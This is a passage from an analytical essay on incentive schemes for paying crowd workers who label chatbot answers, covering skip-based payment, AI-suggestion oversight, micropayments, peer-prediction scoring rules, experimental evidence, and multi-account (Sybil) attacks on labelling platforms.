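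The payer also has to know how much money would make up for the extra effort of labelling carefully, and the 6 cents above is only a guess. Liu and Chen (2017) show in *Sequential Peer Prediction* how a payer without an answer key could find a suitable bonus by trial and error, though their method depends on comparing labellers' answers with one another.

### Double or nothing

The schemes described so far require labellers to answer every question. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) adds an "I'm not sure" button and a payment rule that makes it worth pressing when the labeller is unsure. In one example, the payer hides three gold questions in the task and the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to a gold question doubles the reward, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. A labeller who answers all three correctly earns 80 cents.

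More generally, the payer chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which people should still answer. A correct gold answer multiplies the reward by 1/T, a skip multiplies it by 1, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0. If a worker believes that an answer is right with probability p, giving it multiplies the expected reward by

$$p \times \frac{1}{T} + (1 - p) \times 0 = \frac{p}{T}$$

This is greater than 1 only when p is greater than T. With T at one half, as in the example, a worker who is 70 percent sure multiplies the expected reward by 1.4 by answering. A worker who is 40 percent sure would multiply it by 0.8, and so should skip the question. Since workers don't know which questions are gold, the same reasoning applies to every question.

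Shah and Zhou prove that the payer has little choice but to pay the minimum after one mistake, harsh as that seems. They start from a weak requirement, that someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong should receive the minimum payment. Only one rule, which pays the minimum after any wrong answer, satisfies this and also gives people a strict incentive to answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below. This rule also pays little for guessing. With three two-option gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who clicks at random would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that added up a separate reward for each correct answer.

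Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. They compared it with ordinary pay per correct answer and with a version that offered several levels of confidence, using 35 workers for each combination of task and payment rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower cost. Skipping left fewer answers to combine, but majority votes were still usually more accurate, in many cases with half the errors or fewer. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because workers used the rule only briefly and had little time to look for ways around it.

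A skip button would be useful in value labelling too, since some people have no opinion about what grown children owe their parents. But Shah and Zhou assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, which the payer knows for the gold questions. Confidence in their model is the worker's belief that an answer is correct, while for the pair about the father it can only be the worker's belief that the payer will agree.

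A labeller may firmly prefer answer B but think there is a 90 percent chance that the payer prefers A. Under the rule with T at one half, choosing A multiplies the labeller's expected reward by 1.8, while choosing B multiplies it by 0.2. Skipping the question gives five times the expected reward of answering honestly. Over three gold questions answered honestly, a labeller who matches the payer 90 percent of the time can expect to earn 58 cents, and one who matches 60 percent of the time can expect 17 cents. Although the rule was meant to filter out guesses, here it would filter out labellers who disagree with the payer.

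### When an AI suggestion is usually right

Many labelling tools now show workers an AI model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. This saves time but gives workers less reason to make an effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that as an AI system becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it may become harder and costlier.

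Suppose the payer rewards every correct label, and a worker can catch any mistake in the AI's suggestion by spending 6 cents' worth of time checking it. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of being right by 10 percentage points, so the reward has to be at least 60 cents to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reward has to be at least $6. The payer would owe it on nearly every label, because even a worker who accepts every suggestion without checking is right 99 percent of the time.

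Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that cleverer payment rules don't solve this problem. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers and workers care only about average earnings, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Under any other rule that pays more for greater accuracy, the payment may grow more slowly, but it has no upper limit as the error rate falls. The result covers gold questions, random spot checks and, according to the paper, checks of agreement between workers. It assumes that payments can't fall below zero, so it doesn't rule out fines as a solution. But with an error rate of 1 percent and checks on a tenth of the labels, the fine would have to be $60.

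Their remedy is to make the AI wrong on purpose. On a small random share ρ of the tasks, which they call sentinels, the payer shows a suggestion it knows to be false and pays a bonus b if the worker corrects it. Write s(e) for the chance that a worker making effort e catches an error, and c(e) for the cost of that effort. A worker who cares about average earnings raises their effort until the last bit of it brings in exactly what it costs:

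$$\rho \, b \, s'(e) = c'(e)$$

With sentinels, the required bonus is the same whether the AI is ordinarily wrong once in ten labels or once in a million. If 5 percent of the tasks are sentinels and a careful reader catches nine in ten of them, a bonus of $1.33 per catch covers the 6 cents of effort per label. The payer then spends an average of 6 cents a label on bonuses.

The payer can create sentinels by inserting errors into the AI's suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Reused mistakes are harder to recognize as tests, but the payer needs a stock of them. Yin, Su and Li combined sentinels with a method for choosing which items to label, and tried the combination on survey and protein data with simulated workers. It cost about 70 to 80 percent less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. The experiments did not test whether real workers would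 respond to the bonus as the simulated ones did.

This remedy is hard to apply to value labelling. The payer has to know that the displayed suggestion is wrong, and a suggestion that answer A about the father is better isn't a factual error. The payer could instead show an AI summary of the two answers with a planted factual error, such as attributing the advice on care homes to answer A, and pay people who notice it. That would reward reading without rewarding a particular opinion. But it would depend on the payer controlling the AI, because a labeller who pastes both answers into their own chatbot gets no planted errors.

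### Getting four cents to a stranger

All these schemes assume that the payer can send small sums cheaply. Ordinary payment systems are bad at this because they usually charge a fixed amount per transaction. A common list price for an online card payment in the United States has long been 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. The fee is therefore just over 30 cents on a payment of 4 cents, compared with $58.30, or about 3 percent, on a payment of $2,000.

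Labelling platforms therefore combine small payments into larger transfers. The payer deposits one large sum, the platform adds 4 cents to a labeller's balance for each label, and money leaves the platform only when the labeller cashes out. If a transfer costs 25 cents, that is 5 percent of a $5 balance but more than six times the payment for a single label. In the early 2010s Mechanical Turk also charged a commission of 10 percent, with a minimum of half a cent per task, which is an eighth of a 4-cent payment. Workers without an American or Indian bank account could not withdraw cash and had to spend their earnings on Amazon's site.

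Cryptocurrencies can reach people whom banks don't serve. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The transfer fee depends on the network and how busy it is, not on the amount sent, and can range from a small fraction of a cent to several dollars. At 1 cent per transfer, the fees for paying for all 50,000 labels separately would total $500, a quarter of the original budget. At a tenth of a cent, they would total $50. Labellers who want local cash then have to pay an exchange, which may also set a minimum amount.

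On the Bitcoin Lightning network, two people can make small payments to each other by locking some bitcoin into a channel, which takes one transaction on the public blockchain. They can then pay each other any number of times by signing updated balances in private, and only the final balance goes back on the blockchain. People without a shared channel can send money through other people's channels, whose owners may charge a small fixed fee plus a percentage. If a bitcoin is worth $100,000, then a satoshi, the smallest unit of bitcoin, is worth a tenth of a cent, and a total fee of 1 satoshi takes 2.5 percent of a 4-cent payment. Labellers need a channel with room to receive money, or a company that runs one for them, and the value of their earnings changes with the price of bitcoin.

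A payer may prefer to delay payment even where the technology allows it to be instant. Hao and Duan consider a separate payment for every query costly to implement for mobile users, and a minimum cash-out amount reduces the number of transfers. The minimum also changes who takes part. With a $5 minimum and a 4-cent fee, a labeller has to finish 125 labels before being paid, which takes a careful reader 83 minutes and a random clicker a little over 8. Someone who labels thoughtfully for half an hour and leaves gets nothing, so the minimum most affects casual participants, whom a payer studying public opinion would particularly want to keep.

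A cash-out minimum may also affect how people work. Ho and colleagues cite research by Horton and Chilton, who found that many Mechanical Turk workers aim for round targets such as multiples of 5 cents. Labellers may similarly hurry as they approach the cash-out amount and stop once they reach it. The quota that improved work in Mason and Watts's study resembles a cash-out minimum in some ways, but expecting the same benefit would be risky where random clicking is the quickest way to reach the minimum.

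The delay does give the payer time to check the work and fine careless labellers. A pseudonymous labeller won't return money they have already withdrawn, but the payer can deduct a fine from money still in their account. A $5 balance covers about three fines of $1.67. A new account has no balance, so its owner can click carelessly and abandon it after the first failed check. The payer can solve this by requiring a deposit before work begins, as the labelling platform Sapien has done, but that excludes people who can't spare the money or don't trust an unknown payer to return it.

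## Scoring labellers against one another

Gold questions and spot checks only work if at least some questions have an accepted answer, and on a question of value that answer is usually the payer's own. Economists and computer scientists have designed other payment rules that don't need accepted answers. The payer compares each labeller's answers with those of other labellers and pays by a formula. The simplest formula rewards agreement, and most later ones are meant to fix its faults.

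### Paying for a match

In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game that showed the same picture to two players and rewarded them if their descriptions matched. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, calls this output agreement. Write r for a labeller's answer, and let **1**[...] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Labeller i, compared with labeller j, then scores

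$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j]$$

The trouble is that players do best by guessing what others will say. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should just type "lynx" if few other people would know the species.

The same thing happens with opinions. In each of the family-duties pairs, let A be the answer that favours duty and B the other. Suppose that on five-eighths of the pairs 90 percent of people prefer A, and on the other three-eighths people are evenly divided. Labellers can't see which kind of pair they have been given, but preferring B is evidence that the pair is divisive. By Bayes' rule, it raises the probability of a divisive pair from 3/8 to 3/4, so a labeller who prefers B should expect 40 percent of the others to choose B. A labeller who prefers A should expect only 20 percent to choose B.

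Under output agreement, a labeller who prefers B earns 0.4 points on average by saying so and 0.6 by choosing A. Labellers who prefer A have no reason to choose anything else. If everyone answers to earn the most points, everyone chooses A on every pair, and the payer can't tell the divisive pairs from the rest.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) devised a way to reward honesty even from people who expect to be outvoted. They called it peer prediction, a name that now covers the whole family of such methods. The payer converts each labeller's answer into a forecast of what another labeller will say, and pays the first labeller according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, an answer of B becomes a forecast that the other labeller will choose B with probability 0.4, and an answer of A lowers that probability to 0.2.

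The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score when they state their true probabilities. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, illustrate this with the Brier score. Let x be 1 if the other labeller chooses B and 0 if they choose A, and let q(r) be the forecast that goes with answer r. Then

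$$\text{score}_i = 1 - 2\,\bigl(x_j - q(r_i)\bigr)^2$$

A labeller who prefers B now expects 0.52 points for saying so and 0.44 for choosing A. The honest answer has the higher expected score because 0.4 is this labeller's best forecast.

In the theorem, "truthful" means that honesty is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium: if all the others answer honestly, each labeller earns strictly more on average by being honest than by doing anything else. The theorem doesn't apply when the others are dishonest. If everyone chooses A without looking, each scores 0.92, while honest labellers average 0.64. A labeller who switched to B alone would score only 0.68, so nobody gains by switching. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the answers no longer depend on the content.

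Kong and colleagues show that for questions with two possible answers, a payer can choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. But the payer has to know the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.2 in advance, and a payer who already knows how opinions about family duties are distributed has much less need to buy labels.

### Answers more common than people expect

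Prelec (2004) removed that requirement with a rule he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each labeller answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. For a labeller i who gives answer k, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_m \bar{x}_m \ln\frac{y_{i,m}}{\bar{x}_m}$$

Here x̄ is the share of labellers who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares labellers predicted for it, and yᵢ is this labeller's own prediction. The first term rewards giving an answer that is more common than the crowd predicted. The second, weighted by a positive α, rewards accurate predictions.

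In the example, half the labellers choose B on an evenly divided pair. Those who prefer B predict that 40 percent will choose it and those who prefer A predict 20 percent, so the geometric mean of the predictions is about 28 percent. Answer B therefore scores ln(0.50/0.28), or 0.57, while answer A scores -0.33. On the pairs where only 10 percent prefer B, answer B scores -0.76 and answer A scores 0.15. A labeller who prefers B thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the pair is evenly divided, so they expect to score 0.24 by answering B and -0.21 by answering A.

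The rule works because people who hold a view reasonably take their own opinion as slight evidence that others share it, so they expect the rest of the crowd to underestimate how common it is. The payer doesn't need to know anybody's beliefs, but the theorem assumes that all labellers start with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way. "Truthful" again means that honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score on the first term, though others may tie. The proof strictly requires an infinite crowd, but later versions by Witkowski and Parkes, and by Radanovic and Faltings, work with a few people per question.

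All these versions require a prediction as well as an answer. A labeller paid 4 cents for 40 seconds of reading would also have to estimate a percentage for every pair.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) went back to collecting answers alone, but compared labellers across several items. Two labellers gain a point if they agree on an item they both judged. They lose a point if the first labeller's answer on a second item matches the other's answer on a third. With s as the shared item and u and v as two different items, the score is

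$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[r_i(s) = r_j(s)] - \mathbf{1}[r_i(u) = r_j(v)]$$

The second term measures how often the two would agree if they ignored what was on the screen. Suppose now that half the family-duties pairs lean towards A and half towards B, and that an honest labeller follows a pair's leaning 80 percent of the time. Two honest labellers agree on a shared pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. When each judges a different pair, they agree half the time, so their expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

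| The two labellers | Agree on a shared pair | Agree on two different pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, same outlook | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both honest, opposite outlooks | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a simpler proof of the result and extend it to questions with more than two answers. They start from a table of correlations. For answers k and l,

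$$\Delta_{kl} = P(S_1 = k, S_2 = l) - P(S_1 = k)\,P(S_2 = l)$$

where S₁ and S₂ are what two labellers really think about the same item. The expected score of two honest labellers is the sum of the entries with k = l. In the example, both prefer A with probability 0.34 and each prefers A half the time, so the entry for A is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. The entry for B is the same, which again gives 0.18. Every row and column of the table adds up to zero, so if either labeller's answers ignore the content, the expected score is zero.

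This supports a stronger meaning of "truthful". Under a strongly truthful rule, two labellers earn the most when both are honest, and they can match that only by both swapping their answers, saying A for B and B for A. The Dasgupta and Ghosh rule is strongly truthful for questions with two answers, provided that labellers' opinions are positively correlated and labellers can't tell in advance which items count for the bonus and which for the penalty.

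With more possible answers, the rule requires that each opinion make every different opinion less likely in others, and rating scales usually break that condition. If one person gives an essay 2 out of 5, the next person is more likely to give it 3. Labellers could then earn more by reporting neighbouring grades as the same grade. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 student assessments from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Labels on Anthropic's old eight-point preference scale would probably fail the condition too.

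Shnayder and colleagues' own rule, Correlated Agreement, gives a point for any two answers that tend to occur together, such as 2 and 3. It is informed truthful, a slightly weaker property, which means that no strategy pays more than honesty and ignoring the content pays strictly less, but some other strategies that use the content may pay the same as honesty. The payer has to know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from a large number of items. Shnayder and colleagues chose not to ask for predictions because doing so is cumbersome and people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities".

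The bonus can be modest. If careful reading costs a labeller 6 cents of extra time per pair, as in the earlier examples, a payment of 33 cents per point makes it worthwhile, because honest readers average 0.18 points. Random clickers would average only the basic fee.

### The longer answer

These guarantees assume that labellers who make no effort learn nothing about the item. But anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer. Two labellers who always pick the longer one agree on every shared pair. If the longer answer is A as often as B, their labels on two different pairs match half the time, so their expected score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, almost three times what honest readers earn.

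The hourly figures are worse. At 33 cents a point, labellers who spend 4 seconds on each pair and pick by length would earn about $150 an hour in bonuses, while those who read the pairs would earn $5.40.

If length is unrelated to what people prefer, a labeller who picks by length gains nothing unless others do the same. If a share λ of the crowd picks by length, they average 0.50λ points and the honest readers average 0.18(1 − λ). Picking by length therefore scores higher once λ passes about 26 percent, even ignoring the time saved. Labellers don't need to coordinate, because length is an obvious thing for a bored person to go by. If readers also tend to like longer answers, the threshold is lower still.

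Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every rule that works from the labellers' reports alone, without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed. For any such rule, there are circumstances in which all the labellers would be better off reporting an irrelevant feature that is easy to spot, such as length, than reporting their real judgment. This is because pay depends only on which answers match and which differ, and reports of length can produce the same pattern as honest judgments. The labellers then earn the same pay without the effort of reading.

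A payer can correct for a shortcut it anticipates. For example, it can calculate the penalty from two different pairs in which the longer answer has the same letter. Labellers who pick by length will always agree on those pairs too, so their score falls to 1 − 1 = 0, while honest readers still get 0.18 if length is unrelated to their preferences. But labellers could instead pick by bullet points or by which answer opens with an apology, and the payer would have to anticipate each of these shortcuts.

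### When the disagreement is real

So far the honest labellers have differed only by chance, each following the same leaning 80 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the crowd holds the opposite view on these pairs. Where the majority leans towards A, the minority leans towards B just as strongly. An honest member of the minority agrees with a majority labeller on only 32 percent of shared pairs, which gives an expected score of −0.18. With a random partner, the expected score is

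$$0.3 \times 0.18 + 0.7 \times (-0.18) = -0.072$$

If this labeller reads each pair and then reports the opposite of what they think, their expected score rises from −0.072 to +0.072, the same as an honest majority labeller's. At 33 cents a point, the minority labeller loses 2.4 cents a label by being honest, more than half of the 4-cent fee, and earns an extra 2.4 cents by reporting the majority view.

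The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the same table of correlations describes every labeller, and that everyone knows this. It also requires that one labeller preferring A makes it more likely that another does. This is still true on average across this crowd, where two labellers drawn at random have an expected score of 0.029, so people who don't know which camp they belong to should answer honestly. But most people know whether their views on family duty are unusual. For a labeller who knows they are in the minority, preferring A is evidence that the next person prefers B. Those who don't know at first could learn it from their pay.

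Prelec's rule handles this case somewhat better, but not well. If everyone already knows that 30 percent of people prefer B, the predicted and actual shares are equal and both answers score ln(1), which is zero, so minority labellers neither lose nor gain by answering honestly. If the crowd overestimates the minority at 40 percent, answer B loses 0.29 and answer A gains 0.15, which gives minority labellers who notice the overestimate a reason to lie.

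Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They apply the method to language models, scoring one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. They prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if the pool of participants and experts is large and their beliefs come from one distribution. In their experiments, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through malicious training. But the questions in those experiments had correct answers. A payer using the method on a divided public would need an expert that can relate each camp's answers to the other's, which is hard to do for a pseudonymous account with twenty labels.

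### Rules made for comparisons

Multi-task rules treat items as interchangeable, but comparisons between chatbot answers are often linked. If a labeller prefers answer X to answer Y, that says something about how X and Y would fare against a third answer, Z. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use these links to set the payment. Labeller i compares X with Y, labeller j compares Z with Y, and labeller k compares Z with X. Write each choice as s = 1 if the labeller prefers the first answer named and s = −1 otherwise. Labeller i is paid

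$$\text{score}_i = s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

The first term is a bonus for matching j and the second is a penalty for matching k. Someone who prefers X to Y has reason to think X is good and Y is poor. They should therefore expect Z to do better against Y than against X, which makes j more likely than k to match them. The score is 2, 0 or −2, so a payer who wants to avoid negative payments must add a constant.

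The rule depends on an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer X to Z and most prefer Z to Y, then the majority preferring X to Y must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use satisfies this assumption. With scores of 0.8 for X, 0.4 for Z and 0 for Y, about 60 percent prefer X to Z, 60 percent prefer Z to Y, and 69 percent prefer X to Y. In this example, an honest labeller who compares X with Y averages 0.15 points. The theorem states that the rule is "symmetrically strongly truthful", meaning that honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, apart from the one in which everyone reverses their answers.

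That guarantee covers only strategies based on labellers' real preferences. Choices based on length are perfectly transitive, so they score well under this rule. If everyone picks the longer answer, labeller i scores 2 when Z's length falls between the other two, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.67 if the lengths are in random order. For the three answers above, honest labellers average only about 0.07 across the possible assignments, because they often disagree.

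Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75 percent received a positive average payment with their real preferences, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. The participants were all women between 30 and 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had taken over five minutes to rank the sushi. The researchers chose such a uniform group to limit violations of transitivity, though they report that the rule also held up in more varied groups. They accept that it may fail where preferences are highly polarized, such as in political opinions.

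Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, ask labellers to rank several items instead of choosing between two. The score counts the pairs of items that two labellers put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. For M items it is

$$\text{score} = \binom{M}{2} - 2\,d_\tau$$

where d, the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. Four chatbot answers make six pairs. If two labellers' rankings differ only in the order of the top two answers, the distance is 1 and each scores 4.

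This is output agreement again, applied to each pair of items. It avoids the earlier problem by assuming that the items look alike beforehand, so that nobody expects a particular one to win, and that each labeller's impression of any two items is more likely to match their true order than to reverse it. A labeller who prefers X to Y should then always expect others to do the same. The assumption allows labellers to differ in accuracy but not to have opposite preferences. With a 30 percent minority like the one above, an honest dissenter would expect to score −0.144 on each pair of items, and +0.144 by reversing their answer.

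The guarantee is stronger than usual in that, if the other labellers are honest, honesty gives a labeller at least as good a chance of reaching *any* given score as lying does. This matters when labellers care more about reaching a threshold, such as the minimum score for being rehired, than about their average. To stop everyone from submitting the same fixed ranking, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers and rephrasing them for each labeller. Shuffling doesn't hide the answers' length, and although rephrasing could, the labellers would then be judging different texts. The researchers acknowledge that their rule would work less well if labellers could coordinate on signals that take little effort to judge, such as the author's institution when ranking peer reviews.

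They also ran a test on sushi rankings, with 25 people in each trial. Real rankings generally earned more than random ones, but not at every payment level, contrary to the theory. The average payment fell steadily as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking. Few people think that someone else's taste in sushi is wrong, whereas they may think that of someone else's values.

### What people did when researchers tried it

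The best-known test of peer prediction on people went badly. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had Mechanical Turk workers play a game about Halloween sweets. In each round, the computer picked one of two houses at random. M&M's made up 20 percent of the sweets at one house and 70 percent at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received a sweet from the chosen house and reported which kind it was. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier reports. Each got $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

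Under the first payment rule, honest players would average 91 cents, but they would each get $1.50 if everyone always reported M&M's. The share of games in which everyone did so rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent, and no more than 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Under a second rule, which paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, 36 percent of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

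The researchers then tried two rules for groups of four that made unanimous reports unstable or unprofitable. Players mostly stopped coordinating but didn't become honest, and no game under either rule reached the truthful equilibrium. In a final version, people played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15 to 20 percent in three of the four peer-prediction versions.

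Critics point out that the design favoured fixed pay in several ways. Telling the truth took no effort because players only had to report the sweet on their screen. Lehmann notes that the repeated rounds made it easy to learn how to coordinate, and Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. These are fair objections for value labelling, where reading takes ten times as long as clicking without reading, and fixed pay rewards the latter. A payer could also give each labeller a new partner for every pair and hide the other labellers' answers. But the experiment shows that ordinary workers can find an uninformative equilibrium within minutes, without talking to each other.

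Truth-serum experiments have had better results. Lehmann describes one by Weaver and Prelec (2013), in which people said how much of their earnings they would give away. Those who had to follow through gave 44 percent, while those answering hypothetically said 77 percent. A third group, answering hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn the most under the serum, said 47 percent. Barrage and Lee (2010) ran a similar test with students voting on donations to a public good. The share in favour was 40 percent when the vote was real, 81 percent when it was hypothetical, and 66 percent when the serum was added to the hypothetical vote. The effect appeared only among women and inexperienced participants. John and colleagues (2012) found that psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a survey used the serum.

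Most of these studies told participants that honesty would pay best, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that the studies are evidence that the statement works, rather than the scoring rule. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. Telling some participants that an MIT algorithm could detect truth-telling reduced the bias in the reports, and showing people their scores as they went along added little. Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison of incentive schemes, described earlier, also included a truth-serum message. Lehmann reports that the message produced more accurate answers than paying for accuracy directly. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no effect on questions about health and well-being, but slightly fewer people stuck with a pre-selected answer.

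There is a little evidence that the scores encourage honesty on their own. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants said which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. They saw their truth-serum scores after each answer, but nobody told them that honesty would pay. They claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) ran the test most relevant to effort. Participants had to identify the right one of two boxes of coloured marbles, and could do an extra unpaid task to see a marble drawn from it. One group got fixed pay, another bet on what other participants would answer, and a third bet on the truth. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. People who bet on each other's answers did the extra task more often than those on fixed pay, but less often than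 those who bet on the truth. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on their online polling platform.

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot answers about values. The method with the most support is to tell people that honesty pays best, but this is also hard to justify for such questions. That claim would be false for the minority labeller who loses 2.4 cents a label by being honest, and people who label for a living would have time to discover this.

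### Peer scores or spot checks

A payer with some trusted answers could check a share of the labels and score the rest against other labellers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that the payer would do better to drop the peer scores and pay a fixed amount for every unchecked label. The earlier spot-check example worked this way, and its $1.50 bonus made careful reading worthwhile once the payer checked 10 percent of labels. Above that share, honesty is a dominant strategy, which means it pays best whatever the other labellers do.

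Suppose the payer scores the unchecked labels by the multi-task rule at 33 cents a point, and everyone picks the longer answer. A labeller who starts reading loses 16.7 cents on every unchecked label, because honest labels match the others only by chance. The payer would have to check about 30 percent of labels to make reading worthwhile for that labeller, and about 24 percent just to make an honest crowd better off than one that picks by length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best outcome for everyone.

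One reply is that this argument counts checks but ignores the cost of bonuses. That is reasonable when the reward is a course grade or an online badge, but not when it is money. In the running example, spot-check bonuses average 13.5 cents a label for careful workers, while peer scores cost 6 cents if the crowd is honest. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which honesty was more stable under rules that make it the best-paid equilibrium. They also cite an experiment by Faltings and colleagues (2014) in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, though the experiment allowed many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

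Spot checks need trusted answers, which is a more serious difficulty for value labels. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had student essays in mind, which a teaching assistant can grade. A payer that spot-checks labels about family duties pays people for agreeing with its staff, while peer scores pay them for agreeing with the crowd, so people with minority views lose money either way. A compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) arranges people in a tree, checks those at the top against trusted answers, and scores everyone else against the people above them. This makes honesty the only equilibrium for essays, but on a question of value it would reward every labeller in the tree, directly or indirectly, for matching the payer's opinion. Like all the peer rules, it also assumes that the accounts it compares belong to different people.

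## One person with many accounts

On an open platform, the five labellers who judge a pair may be one person with five accounts. Douceur (2002) named this kind of deception in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. Keeping copies on several machines protects a file only if the machines are really separate, just as five labels are better than one only if they come from five people.

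### Why an open platform can't rule it out

Douceur considers a computer whose only contact with strangers is through messages. If no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct way to show that two accounts have different owners is to set a task that one owner couldn't do alone. For example, a payer could require every account to label pairs during the same ten minutes. Douceur proves that an owner with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants, so someone who clicks ten times as fast as a slow reader can run ten accounts. If the tests happen at different times, an owner can run any number of accounts by passing with one and then moving on to the next.

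Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones doesn't stop one person from running many accounts. If a new account needs three others to vouch for it, anyone who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concludes that a system without an identity authority could rule out the attack only if all participants had nearly equal resources and ran their tests at the same time, which no large system can arrange. The authority may be indirect. For instance, a payer that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can get. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person receives exactly one identity. But the proof is about guaranteeing that the attack is impossible, and a payer may be satisfied if extra accounts cost more than they bring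 in.

### Accounts opened for the pay

Many people who open extra accounts want more money and don't care about the results. One account can judge each of the 10,000 family-duties pairs only once, so it can earn at most $400. A person with five accounts could supply all 50,000 labels and collect the full $2,000. Extra accounts can also replace any the payer bans, and under multi-task scoring they can earn bonuses by agreeing with one another.

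Suppose an account costs $2 to open, including the owner's time. At 4 cents a label, the owner earns that back after 50 labels, which take 200 seconds if they click at random. A ban therefore deters the owner only if it comes before the fiftieth label or makes them forfeit something worth more than their profit.

In the earlier spot-check example, the payer checked a tenth of the labels and random clickers failed half of those checks, so they failed one check per 20 labels. If the payer closes an account at the first failure, a random clicker earns about 80 cents from it and loses $1.20 overall. If the payer waits for the third failure, the account lasts about 60 labels and the clicker makes a profit of 40 cents. But the stricter rule also removes honest dissenters. Careful readers who match the payer's answers 60 percent of the time fail one check per 25 labels, so their accounts last only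 slightly longer than a random clicker's.

Holding back pay lets the payer wait longer before closing accounts. With the $5 minimum cash-out described earlier, an account has to stay open for 125 labels before its owner can collect any money. If the payer closes accounts at the third failure, the chances of getting that far are as follows.

| Labeller | Labels per failed check | Reaches the $5 cash-out |
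|---|---|---|
| Careful, matches the payer 90% | 100 | 87% |
| Careful, matches the payer 60% | 25 | 12% |
| Clicks at random | 20 | 5% |

A random clicker's account now brings in 24 cents on average and still costs $2, so opening one loses money. But about seven in eight careful people with minority views also lose everything they have earned, unless the checks test attention instead of opinion.

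### Accounts opened to steer the result

Other people open extra accounts because they want chatbots to give particular advice. Pay helps cover their costs, but they would do this without it, so they may continue even when each account loses money.

Suppose the payer draws five labels at random for each pair, all accounts are equally active, and an attacker holds a share s of them. The probability that the attacker supplies at least three of the five labels is

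$$P(\text{at least 3 of 5}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} s^k (1-s)^{5-k}$$

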